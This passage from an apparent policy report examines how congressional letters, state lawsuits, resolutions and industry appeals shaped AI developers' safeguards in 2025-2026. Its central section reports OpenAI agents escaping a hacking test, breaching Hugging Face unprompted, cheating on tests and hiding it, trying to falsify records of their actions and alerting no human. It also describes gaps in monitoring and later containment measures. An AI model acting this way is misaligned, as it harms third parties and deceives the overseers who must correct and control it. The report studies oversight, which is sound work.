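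These suits are evidence, but not proof, that the 2025 changes failed. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, and a company can lose a consumer protection case over what it did before it improved. Part of the complaint concerns adults, whom parental controls were not meant to help. Politics may also have influenced which states sued. Only eight did, although 42 had joined the subpoena, and seven of the eight have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

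The remedies the states requested are more informative than their allegations, because states would have little reason to ask courts to strengthen protections they thought adequate. OpenAI already knew about the agreeableness problem that the states alleged. In August 2025 it said that its new model, GPT-5, was less sycophantic than an earlier one and that it was working on further improvements. Raine had complained at the hearing that controls for teenagers would not help a 20-year-old whom a chatbot talked to in the same way. If agreeing with people keeps them talking, making its models less agreeable could cost OpenAI more than adding a settings page for parents did.

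Outside tests remain the best evidence that the first round of safeguards was inadequate. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* notes that the group rated ChatGPT's mental health support an "Unacceptable Risk" in late 2025, after both the retraining and the parental controls. OpenAI's decision to add more protections in August 2026 suggests the same, though companies also improve products that already work.

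The states can make inaction very expensive. They sued after Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). If OpenAI feared a settlement a tenth as large, cutting the chance of it by one percentage point would be worth $18 million, which would pay for a lot of engineering. Hawley's subcommittee could not offer a comparable incentive unless Congress passed one of the bills.

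### What the companies say for themselves

Meta said the passages about children were errors that contradicted its real policies. That is hard to accept, since according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. Meta spokesman Andy Stone conceded that such conversations should never have been allowed and that enforcement had been inconsistent.

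OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". The second point is fair, because a chatbot has to respond to an enormous range of conversations and some teenagers will defeat any control. But it is a poor answer to a complaint about what OpenAI told customers, since a company can describe an imperfect product honestly.

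The better defence is that safeguards burden other people. Altman wrote that teenage safety conflicts with adults' privacy and freedom, and age prediction is an example. Harvey puts ChatGPT's audience at 800 million people a week. If the system mistook 1% of them for teenagers, eight million adults would lose features or have to prove their age, usually with a selfie sent to an outside company. Alerting parents could also expose a private conversation if the alarm were false. Senators who ask for "robust" age checks are also asking for these burdens, and nobody at the hearing spoke for the people who would bear them.

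Anand made a more modest argument for Character.AI, saying that nobody yet knows whether long, open-ended chats are good or bad for young people. That is a reasonable ground for keeping children away until the answer is known, but it was equally true when the app was rated for ages 12 and over.

OpenAI also wants states to make rules for "the entire AI industry", not for one company. It has an obvious interest in this, but its argument is valid. Although the attorneys general sent their December letter to several developers, they sent their June subpoena only to OpenAI, and a teenager whom ChatGPT turns away can open a different chatbot.

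## Congressional inquiries into OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. Between July 31 and September 10, members of Congress sent OpenAI at least six letters about the breach.

OpenAI announced bigger changes in the following months than it had after any earlier letter or hearing. It paused training twice, began training its models without live internet access, and invited outside assessors into the company. But the letters were mostly requests for information, and OpenAI left many of the questions unanswered. Disclosure and safeguards are separate outcomes here, because a company can fix many problems without telling Congress much about them.

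### What OpenAI had promised before the first letter

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. It said it was adopting strict controls that would slow its research, and promised to share more once it had finished investigating.

Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that executives at other AI companies wanted to know how the hack had happened, and OpenAI told the magazine it would publish a technical report. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

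By July 29, OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model behind most of the attack. It had also arranged for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, to examine the models' behaviour and publish their findings. In a podcast interview released on July 28, Altman said OpenAI had "paused training" after discovering the breach.

OpenAI had announced an incident report, an outside investigation, tighter controls and some kind of pause before Congress sent its first letter. The letters did not prompt these measures, but they could still have affected how much OpenAI disclosed or how far it tightened the controls.

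### Six letters in six weeks

Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, signed the first and mildest letter on July 31 (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They requested a briefing and said they looked forward to working with the industry. A briefing leaves no public record, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI gave one or what the two learned.

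On August 10, Representative Greg Casar and 28 House colleagues sent a letter asking OpenAI to publish its logs of the incident and answer 23 questions by August 24 (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They asked when OpenAI had first noticed the breach, whether anyone had warned it, and how often its models had reached the internet without permission. They also quoted Altman's remark about pausing training and asked why, if training had resumed, he thought that was safe.

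One question, like the 2024 letters, was about whether OpenAI had kept its own promises. The House members said that in February 2026 OpenAI had released a model it rated as a high cybersecurity risk, without some of the safeguards called for by its Preparedness Framework (its policy on dangerous capabilities). OpenAI justified this by saying that the model could not act alone for long periods, but admitted that it had no robust way to test for that ability. The members argued that, after July, OpenAI's models clearly had that ability.

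OpenAI replied on August 31, a week late. Casar (2026) called the response "insufficient" two days later and set a new deadline of September 15.

Three senators wrote the following week. Hawley, who had led the 2025 inquiry into chatbots, opened an investigation in the Homeland Security subcommittee he chaired. Axios' *Scoop* reported that he wanted answers to 16 questions and a wide range of documents by October 1. He called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that the company had "redacted many important details" from its incident report.

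Blumenthal (2026) sent seven questions, with answers due on September 24. He asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment, and asked why OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3 after acknowledging that it was "less monitorable". ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about the risks of OpenAI's models.

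| Date | From | Main request | Deadline | Publicly known response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 31 | Ogles and Ramirez | A briefing | None | None |
| August 10 | Casar and 28 colleagues | The logs and answers to 23 questions | August 24 | A reply on August 31, without the logs |
| September 2 | Casar | Full answers to the same questions | September 15 | None |
| September 9 | Hawley | Documents and answers to 16 questions | October 1 | A statement to the press |
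| September 9 | Blumenthal | A list of all escapes and answers to six other questions | September 24 | None |
| September 10 | Van Hollen | Access for federal agencies | Immediately | The same statement to the press |

In that statement, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report. Hawley had written because he thought that report left too much out. Neither side seems to have published any answers OpenAI gave by the September deadlines. OpenAI may have sent documents privately, and a senator who is still investigating has reasons not to release them.

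### What Congress learned

In its reply, OpenAI mostly pointed the House members to material that was already public. Casar listed a conference talk, a blog post, the METR and Redwood investigation, and reports by Hugging Face and by JFrog, which makes the software that OpenAI's agents had exploited.

That material did answer many of the 23 questions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26 with the full technical report, dates the models' first unauthorised internet access to May 26 and says OpenAI connected them to the Hugging Face attack on July 20. OpenAI also made two admissions that are credible because they are embarrassing. It said that an internal team had noticed warning signs in late May, and that its monitors of the models' reasoning had not been running on the tests in question.

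It is hard to credit the House members with much of this, because OpenAI had promised a report in July and any investigator would have asked for a timeline. A better sign of their influence would be answers to their more unusual questions. Those are largely the ones that OpenAI left out. Casar listed nine gaps:

- how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission during training or testing;
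- whether press reports of disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests were true;
- how OpenAI had rated the models under its Preparedness Framework, and whether the required safeguards were in place;
- how often in the past year models used inside the company had exceeded their permissions, and whom OpenAI had told;
- whether it had informed law enforcement or any government agency;
- the exact task and scoring it had given the models;
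- whether it had found every unauthorised action;
- what became of the credentials and data the models took;
- whether it would guarantee that nothing similar could happen again, and stop pursuing self-improving AI until it could.

Some of these requests were unreasonable. No engineer could honestly give the guarantee, and complete logs might contain working attack methods and stolen passwords. OpenAI could have removed those parts or shown the logs to committee staff in private. But security is a poor reason to withhold the number of escapes, because knowing it would not help anyone attack a computer.

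The outside investigators also saw only part of the incident. Casar complained that METR and Redwood had only six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. They therefore could not study what the agents had done in May, or the agents' attack on OpenAI's own network between July 13 and July 19. Blumenthal gave a different figure, citing the New York Times to say that the data covered a single week.

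Even so, they found facts that OpenAI had not disclosed in July: about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, some had tried to falsify records of their actions, and none had alerted a human. OpenAI had let people it didn't control publish damaging facts about it, which Google did not do for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Soon afterwards, other researchers found nearly 20,000 posts by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's on an abandoned German website. According to Blumenthal, they suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June. The researchers had no special access, yet they found something OpenAI had not disclosed in answer to Casar's question about other incidents.

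### A hearing without Altman

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30, the day before his deadline. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that he had invited Altman, who declined. No congressional subpoena seems to have followed Altman's refusal. Meta and other companies had also skipped Hawley's chatbot hearing a year earlier.

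The senators instead heard from outside experts. METR's president, Chris Painter, explained that the attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of a larger effort by the agents to cheat on their tests and hide the cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, recommended stronger monitoring and independent evaluations throughout a model's development. He also wanted developers to keep their models' reasoning readable by humans. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that nobody in government knew how many such incidents there had been.

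The senators disagreed about what they wanted from OpenAI. Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst, from opposite parties, both feared that slowing down would help China, while Ruben Gallego doubted that China would let rogue agents loose on its tightly controlled internet. As in 2023, the hearing showed companies that senators were alarmed but not which safeguards would satisfy them.

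For disclosure, the letters and the hearing reached only the second step of the outcome scale, words or information.

### What OpenAI changed

The safeguards went much further. Most of OpenAI's changes answered the breach closely and the letters only loosely:

| Change | Date in 2026 | Had a legislator asked for it? | OpenAI's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | August 26 | Not before OpenAI promised it | To share what it had learned |
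| METR and Redwood investigation | Announced July 29 | No | To assess the models' behaviour and inform its own report |
| Two-week pause of some training | Announced August 18 | No, though House members asked about a pause | The breach and the hacking ability of its next model |
| Monitoring of its strongest models in all training and tests that use tools | August | House members asked whether it monitored such tests | Its monitors had not covered the tests behind the breach |
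| Second pause | September 20 to October 1 | No | A research model had reached the internet |
| Training without live internet access | October | Not specifically | Isolated computers alone had not contained its models |
| Control Room, a system for halting models | November 9 | House members asked what it would have taken to stop the breach | To track and stop AI workloads |
| Assessors working inside OpenAI | November 16 | Nearly: three legislators objected to limits on the first investigation | To have outsiders evaluate its models and safeguards |
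| Safety review before each stage of a model's use | Described November 18 | No | To have stronger evidence of safety before proceeding |

#### The August pause

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold after that, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

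OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for pacing development: the breach, and early evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that rating, which required stronger safeguards. Under its own policy, OpenAI would therefore have had to tighten its controls that autumn even if no model had attacked anyone.

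In early August, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the hack until it could run them responsibly. This came closer to asking for a pause than anything Congress had done. But neither Congress nor the states can take much credit for the announced pause in training, because Altman had already spoken of one in July and the attorneys general's demand was about tests.

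Outsiders could not check whether training had stopped. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called the announcement "the case for safety by press release", according to the technology site tbreak.

#### The September pause

The second pause began after OpenAI's monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

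OpenAI named a specific technical failure as the trigger for the pause, and none of the senators' questions would have required a pause to answer. The dates do suggest a possible link to the inquiries, since Blumenthal's deadline fell during the pause, Hawley's hearing took place the day before it ended, and Hawley's deadline was the day it ended.

Less than four weeks after OpenAI described the improved isolation in its August safeguards, a model had found another way onto the internet. OpenAI's monitors detected it this time, whereas in July agents had been online for 11 days before a security alert led OpenAI to them. A senator could usefully ask how quickly the monitors detected the model, which OpenAI did not disclose.

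#### Containment and halting

In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline training environments and teams of models that try to break out of them. By November, a model that reached the internet would trigger an alert and an automatic pause. Control Room could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The 35 seconds starts only when a person or an automatic system gives the order to halt. It is separate from the 30 minutes that an August rule gave staff to pause a suspicious job, which was time to decide whether a severe alert was false. Control Room would have done little in July because nobody knew there was anything to halt.

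Among other things, the House members asked whether OpenAI monitored internal tests by default, what would have been needed to stop the agents, and what rules governed when staff reported an incident to outsiders. By November, OpenAI had new measures on all three subjects, including a process for employees to propose that it disclose an incident publicly.

The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, however, because anyone who studied the breach would have made a similar list. On July 21, almost three weeks before the House members wrote, OpenAI had already said that the breach showed a need for better monitoring during internal testing.

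#### Assessors inside the company

The change that Congress most plausibly influenced is the one OpenAI announced on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* said that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine the company's models and safeguards on site. It also set out rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and what the assessors could publish.

Casar, Hawley and Blumenthal had complained that OpenAI restricted the first investigation, and Hobbhahn had recommended independent evaluation at Hawley's hearing. Blumenthal had also used his letter to promote his bill for mandatory independent audits. Embedded assessors are a cheaper and more flexible version of what that bill would require, and the threat model predicts that a worried company would offer such an alternative.

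But reporters and outside researchers had made the same complaint, and METR and Apollo presumably wanted better access for their own reasons. California also sued OpenAI that day, although the assessors' terms must have taken more than a day to negotiate. Legislators probably helped make a restricted investigation look inadequate, but others did too.

OpenAI also became slower to release models, holding back some, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Blumenthal had criticised the release of GPT-6 Astra, but Astra's Critical rating explains the extra caution at least as well as his criticism does.

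Most of these measures belong on the third step of the scale, announced change. The assessors could move them to the fourth by confirming that the measures are operating.

### How much the breach explains

The breach is a much stronger confounder than any lawsuit or press report in the earlier cases, because it damaged OpenAI directly. The agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. After such a breach, a developer has to fix its containment before it can safely continue operating, whether or not Congress responds.

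OpenAI attributed the August changes to the breach and to Astra, not to anything Congress had said. A company's own explanation is weak evidence, but the September pause supports this one, because a new escape led OpenAI to pause again even though no one had written to request it.

The cost of the monitoring makes a purely political motive less plausible. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If that work cost $1 billion a year, the monitoring would cost $200 million. To be worth that expense solely as a way to avoid a law that would cost OpenAI $2 billion, the monitoring would have to cut the chance of the law passing by at least ten percentage points.

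Monitoring would be worth more to OpenAI if it made a more drastic law less likely. If a law halting advanced AI development would cost the company $50 billion, reducing the chance of it passing by 0.4 percentage points would be worth $200 million. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar announced plans for a bill that would pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. However, OpenAI had already adopted the monitoring in August, and Congress had repeatedly failed to pass even narrow regulations on technology companies.

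Comparing OpenAI with its rivals cannot separate the effect of the letters from that of the breach, because OpenAI had both. The comparison does give some evidence about industry-wide causes. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, which suggests that customers or new technology were not pushing the whole industry towards a pause.

OpenAI's own history is a more useful comparison. When Congress sent it letters about safety in 2024, the company had not suffered a breach, and it offered only reassurance about its most expensive promise, the 20% computing pledge. It accepted large costs and delays in 2026, when the letters followed a breach. The models were far more dangerous by then and Congress was more alarmed, so the breach was not the only difference between the two cases. Still, most of the containment measures would probably exist even if nobody in Congress had written.

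The letters may have influenced OpenAI more after the initial embarrassment had passed, because expecting to answer questions in September gave it a reason not to relax in August. This effect is plausible but very hard to detect while the company is also dealing with new escapes.

### Alabama's subpoena and California's number

On August 24, the day the House members' first deadline expired, Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall announced a subpoena for all potentially relevant documents, data and information (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). He was investigating whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws.

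Marshall and Casar wanted much the same information from OpenAI, but only Marshall could go to court if the company failed to answer. When OpenAI's answer disappointed Casar, he could only write again.

The subpoena had no visible effect on safeguards. OpenAI had already announced the August pause, and it published its incident report two days after the subpoena, far too soon for the subpoena to have prompted it. The subpoena's effect on disclosure is unclear because companies send subpoenaed documents to investigators, not the public. Marshall may have received much more than Congress did, or he may still be in dispute with OpenAI's lawyers.

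California's case gives a better idea of what a state can obtain. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it had developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. Bonta says in the complaint that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

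Casar had twice asked for counts of this kind, and Blumenthal had asked for a full list, but the public got a number only when an office with the power to sue included one in a complaint. The lawsuit claims that OpenAI had disclosed just 28 of the incidents, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026).

The comparison has weaknesses. "Lost control" may cover more than the unauthorised internet access that Casar first asked about, and OpenAI may not have finished counting by September. Legal power did not guarantee cooperation either. Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that Bonta accused OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations.

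Bonta has also asked for a court order requiring safeguards. If he wins, OpenAI might have to keep measures it can now withdraw at any time.

### The hearings in preparation

Democrat Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, was preparing hearings on AI in November. The immediate reason was a finding by government watchdogs, not the breach. They had found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would all draw up proposals for a terrorist attack in the United States when investigators asked, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*.

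That makes the hearings a promising test of what legislators can achieve by themselves, because outsiders can check the result. Investigators could give the same four chatbots similar requests before the hearings, a few weeks after them and a year later, much as the FTC sent teenagers back to the same game shops. They should change the wording each time so that a company can't pass by blocking a few known prompts. The baseline should be the watchdogs' original results, because the companies have known since November that hearings were coming and may improve their chatbots beforehand.

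The committee could also ask each of the four companies for something slightly different. If it asked only one to report attack-planning requests to an outside body within a day, and only that company began doing so, the hearing would be a likely cause. If all four just refused more requests, fear of bad publicity would explain the change equally well.

On containment, the committee could ask OpenAI how many times a model has reached the internet since October 1 and how long the company took to notice, figures it did not give Casar. It could also ask whether OpenAI has ever used Control Room in an emergency, and what the embedded assessors have asked to see but not been shown. The false-statements law would make the answers more reliable than another blog post.

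The committee will also need someone from OpenAI to answer its questions. If Altman declines again, Hassan and her colleagues will have to decide whether to seek a subpoena.

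## Resolutions and public appeals addressed to governments or the whole industry

Formal resolutions on AI usually ask nothing of developers, unlike the letters about the Hugging Face breach, which asked one company for answers. Of nine resolutions that legislators proposed between 2018 and 2026 in California, Congress, Ohio, Pennsylvania and the European Parliament, eight called on a government or legislature to act.

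The clearest request to developers as a group came from five state legislators, not from a legislative chamber. In September 2026, they asked every frontier developer to join an agreement on slowing down. Some developers took steps toward a slowdown that autumn, but their leaders had already been discussing one before the legislators asked.

### Nine resolutions

| Resolution | Who proposed it | Addressed to | Main request | Fate |
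|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 | Kevin Kiley | Developers and policymakers | Follow the 23 Asilomar principles | Adopted |
| European Parliament, October 2020 | Ibán García del Blanco | European Commission | Propose a law on the ethics of AI | Adopted |
| US House, December 2020 | Will Hurd | Federal government | Base national AI strategy on five principles | Adopted |
| US House, January 2023 | Ted Lieu | Congress | Focus on AI | No action after referral to committee |
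| US Senate, November 2025 | Chris Coons and Tom Cotton | Federal government | Preserve American dominance in AI | Sent to committee |
| European Parliament, November 2025 | Christel Schaldemose | European Commission | Set a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions | Adopted |
| Ohio, one in each chamber | State legislators | Congress | Reject a ban on state AI laws | In committee |
| Pennsylvania House, March 2026 | State legislators | Congress | Stop work on such a ban | Approved by committee in April 2026 |

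California's resolution is the exception. It endorsed principles that researchers had written at a conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017. One principle is that teams building AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". That is a real and demanding request to developers, but Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, had signed the principles before the Legislature took them up. If either company later acted in line with the principles, its leaders' own views would explain that at least as well as the resolution.

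The U.S. House of Representatives' *Expressing the sense of the House of Representatives* (2020) covers subjects from school science to export controls. In its most cautious passage, the House said national security agencies should prioritize AI for non-critical tasks until the systems were reliable enough for more critical ones. This might have interested developers hoping to sell to the Pentagon, but the House did not ask developers to test anything.

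Lieu had ChatGPT write his 2023 resolution, which was a good way to get Congress's attention. Congress Docket's *Expressing support for Congress to focus on artificial intelligence* (2023) lists only that Lieu introduced it and the House sent it to the science committee, both on January 26.

The state resolutions are about who gets to regulate AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but proposals for such a ban have continued. The Ohio House's *Urge Congress to reject any moratorium on state AI laws* and its Senate counterpart, *Urge Congress to reject moratorium on state regulation of AI*, are still in committee. Pennsylvania's resolution, summarised in FastDemocracy's *HR 425* (2026), also reaffirms the state's authority to legislate. If such resolutions helped to defeat a ban, they would indirectly affect developers by keeping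 state laws in force, but only developers subject to those laws.

The European Parliament cannot introduce EU laws, so it asks the Commission to. The Commission had begun consulting on AI rules in February 2020, before Parliament's resolution that year, so the resolution may not have prompted the AI Act proposal that followed six months later. Parliament's 2025 resolution came the day after Character.AI finished removing open-ended chat for minors, so it could not have caused that change, the best-known of the kind it recommended.

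### Resolutions in favour of speed

A legislative statement can also push developers away from caution. In *Affirming the critical importance of preserving the United States’ advantage*, Coons and Cotton call American primacy in AI "a national imperative" and want the government to give American companies priority access to advanced chips. They don't mention testing or model safety. Senator Chris Coons' office lists four cosponsors, two from each party, in *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America’s artificial intelligence dominance* (2025).

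If resolutions reveal what Congress may do next, as Gersen and Posner argue, developers could infer from this one that senators in both parties would be reluctant to slow them down. In the earlier example of a law costing $100 million, cutting its chance of passing from 0.30 to 0.10 was worth $20 million to the developer. If the resolution persuaded the developer that the chance was already only 0.25, it would spend no more than $15 million to cut it to 0.10.

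That is only the model's prediction, and six senators are a small part of the Senate. A senator can also want to beat China without opposing safeguards. Two months before introducing the resolution, Coons asked a witness about the obstacles to independent testing of chatbots.

### How much a missing citation proves

No developer is known to have cited any of these nine resolutions when changing a safeguard. This is only limited evidence that the resolutions had no effect, because companies rarely say which outside pressures influenced them, and a search can miss the few that do.

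Suppose a resolution has a 20% chance of influencing some developer, an influenced developer has a 30% chance of saying so publicly, and a search has a 50% chance of finding that statement. If the resolution did influence a developer, the search would miss it 85% of the time. Finding nothing should therefore lower the estimate only from 20% to about 17.5%.

A better reason to expect little effect is that eight of the nine resolutions contain no request that a developer could carry out. Even if the House's 2020 principles had inspired an executive, nobody could identify a safeguard that matched them more closely than it matched ordinary good practice. Most of the resolutions were meant to shape laws, and they might still have done so.

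### An appeal to every developer at once

On September 3, 2026, five lawmakers who had led work on their states' frontier AI laws urged tech companies to slow down, a request that developers could carry out, at least in principle (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). The signers were Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores of New York, Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois, and Scott Wiener of California.

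The signers called on all frontier developers to immediately negotiate and set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. It would last until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken progress on capabilities. The signers said the framework would not replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

Wiener's California State Senate announcement, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, linked the appeal to new reports on the Hugging Face breach and to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released the same day. The appeal contained no deadline or threat.

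#### Why verification matters

A slowdown is the kind of safeguard that a focal point cannot produce, because each developer gains by racing while its rivals wait. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the problem in those terms in July. With invented numbers, the payoffs to one developer might look like this:

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
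|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 3 | 0 |
| It races | 5 | 2 |

Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

If the two agree to slow down and let outsiders inspect them, one that is caught cheating gets 2 instead of 5, because its rival starts racing at once. With a probability *v* of being caught, cheating is worth *2v + 5(1 − v)* on average. That is less than 3 when *v* is above two-thirds, so the agreement can then hold without any fine.

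The demand for independent verification was the most useful part of the appeal. The signers left the rest open, including how much developers should slow down, what they should measure, who would inspect them, and what would happen if someone cheated. Developers therefore had a subject to negotiate but no specific proposal to agree on.

More detailed designs existed, such as *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI. It starts with tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails them, its developer pauses certain work, and other developers are told and pause related work too. They resume only after adding precautions and meeting a safety threshold. In one version, a single auditor tests every developer's models. A legislator could have asked companies to accept or reject that version by a set date, which would have made a refusal easy to see.

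### What developers were saying before September

The idea of slowing down was already popular inside the companies. In June, Axios reported that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous AI (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on July 28 by 1,171 employees of frontier developers, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. A day later, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) gave a higher count.

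Many of the signers led the AI development they wanted to be able to slow. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon.

In a comment on the employees' statement, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like developers to start designing ways to coordinate "voluntarily, even before the USG gets involved". The legislators made a very similar appeal five weeks later.

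The day after the employees' statement, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. By August OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some of its training.

### The September call and the accord

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 28 | Employees ask the US government for tools to pace AI |
| September 3 | Five state legislators ask developers for a joint framework |
| September 12–13 | Amodei calls for a slowdown |
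| September 18 | Chatbot subscribers sue four developers under antitrust law |
| September 29 | Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House |
| November 30 | Anthropic announces a training delay; OpenAI proposes agreed limits |
| December 4 | Anthropic criticises OpenAI's proposed measure |

Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay published about ten days after the appeal. Each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step straight away.

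Amodei said two things had persuaded him: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He said a pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, so developers would not have known what to do with the extra time.

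Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the call, which Hassabis also backed. Karpf was wary of letting the industry police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In late September, PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported a similar view from analysts and former government evaluators, who thought the two companies were seeking public favour and trying to set their own terms.

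A market leader has something to gain from a slowdown that keeps every company in its current position. But that motive better explains why a leader would support a general agreement than why Anthropic would take steps alone, since those steps let rivals catch up.

#### Who should go first

By mid-September, almost everyone was asking someone else to act. The employees had appealed to the federal government, while the state legislators had appealed to the developers because they expected government to be slow. Amodei wrote that some of the most useful coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed President Trump's resistance, competition and profit among the obstacles.

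Trump's answer was to hand the job back to the companies. On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI joined him in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use;
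2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

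The accord comes closest to what the legislators wanted, since several competitors signed one text and accepted outside checks. But it doesn't limit how fast companies may develop AI, so an auditor could confirm that a company had all four layers in place even if it was training models as quickly as it could. The request also came from a president, who had much more to offer these companies than five state legislators did, including contracts and a say over any federal law.

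### The antitrust obstacle

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. Two airlines that agreed to fly fewer planes would probably be breaking it. An agreement between AI developers to release better models more slowly looks similar, because customers would pay the same subscription for a product that improved less.

According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), chatbot subscribers sued on September 18, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an unlawful agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

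The lawsuit may not succeed. Several executives can praise the same idea in public without having made a deal, and the law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government to regulate them. The legislators' request is riskier because it called for competitors to negotiate limits with each other. A company's lawyers could reasonably have advised against even attending the meeting.

State legislators can give private companies some protection from federal antitrust law, but a public appeal is not enough. Under the Supreme Court's 1980 ruling in *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum*, the state must clearly express a policy of allowing the conduct and actively supervise it, which requires a statute and officials to carry it out. Congress can also grant an exemption, as the 1994 video game bill would have done for joint work on ratings.

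A formal exemption could also let companies use private meetings about safety limits to discuss prices or keep out a new rival. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help developers with matters such as sharing test results, but it seems less likely to reassure them about a binding speed limit, the part of the legislators' request that most resembles a restraint on trade.

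### A delay, a waiting period and a disputed yardstick

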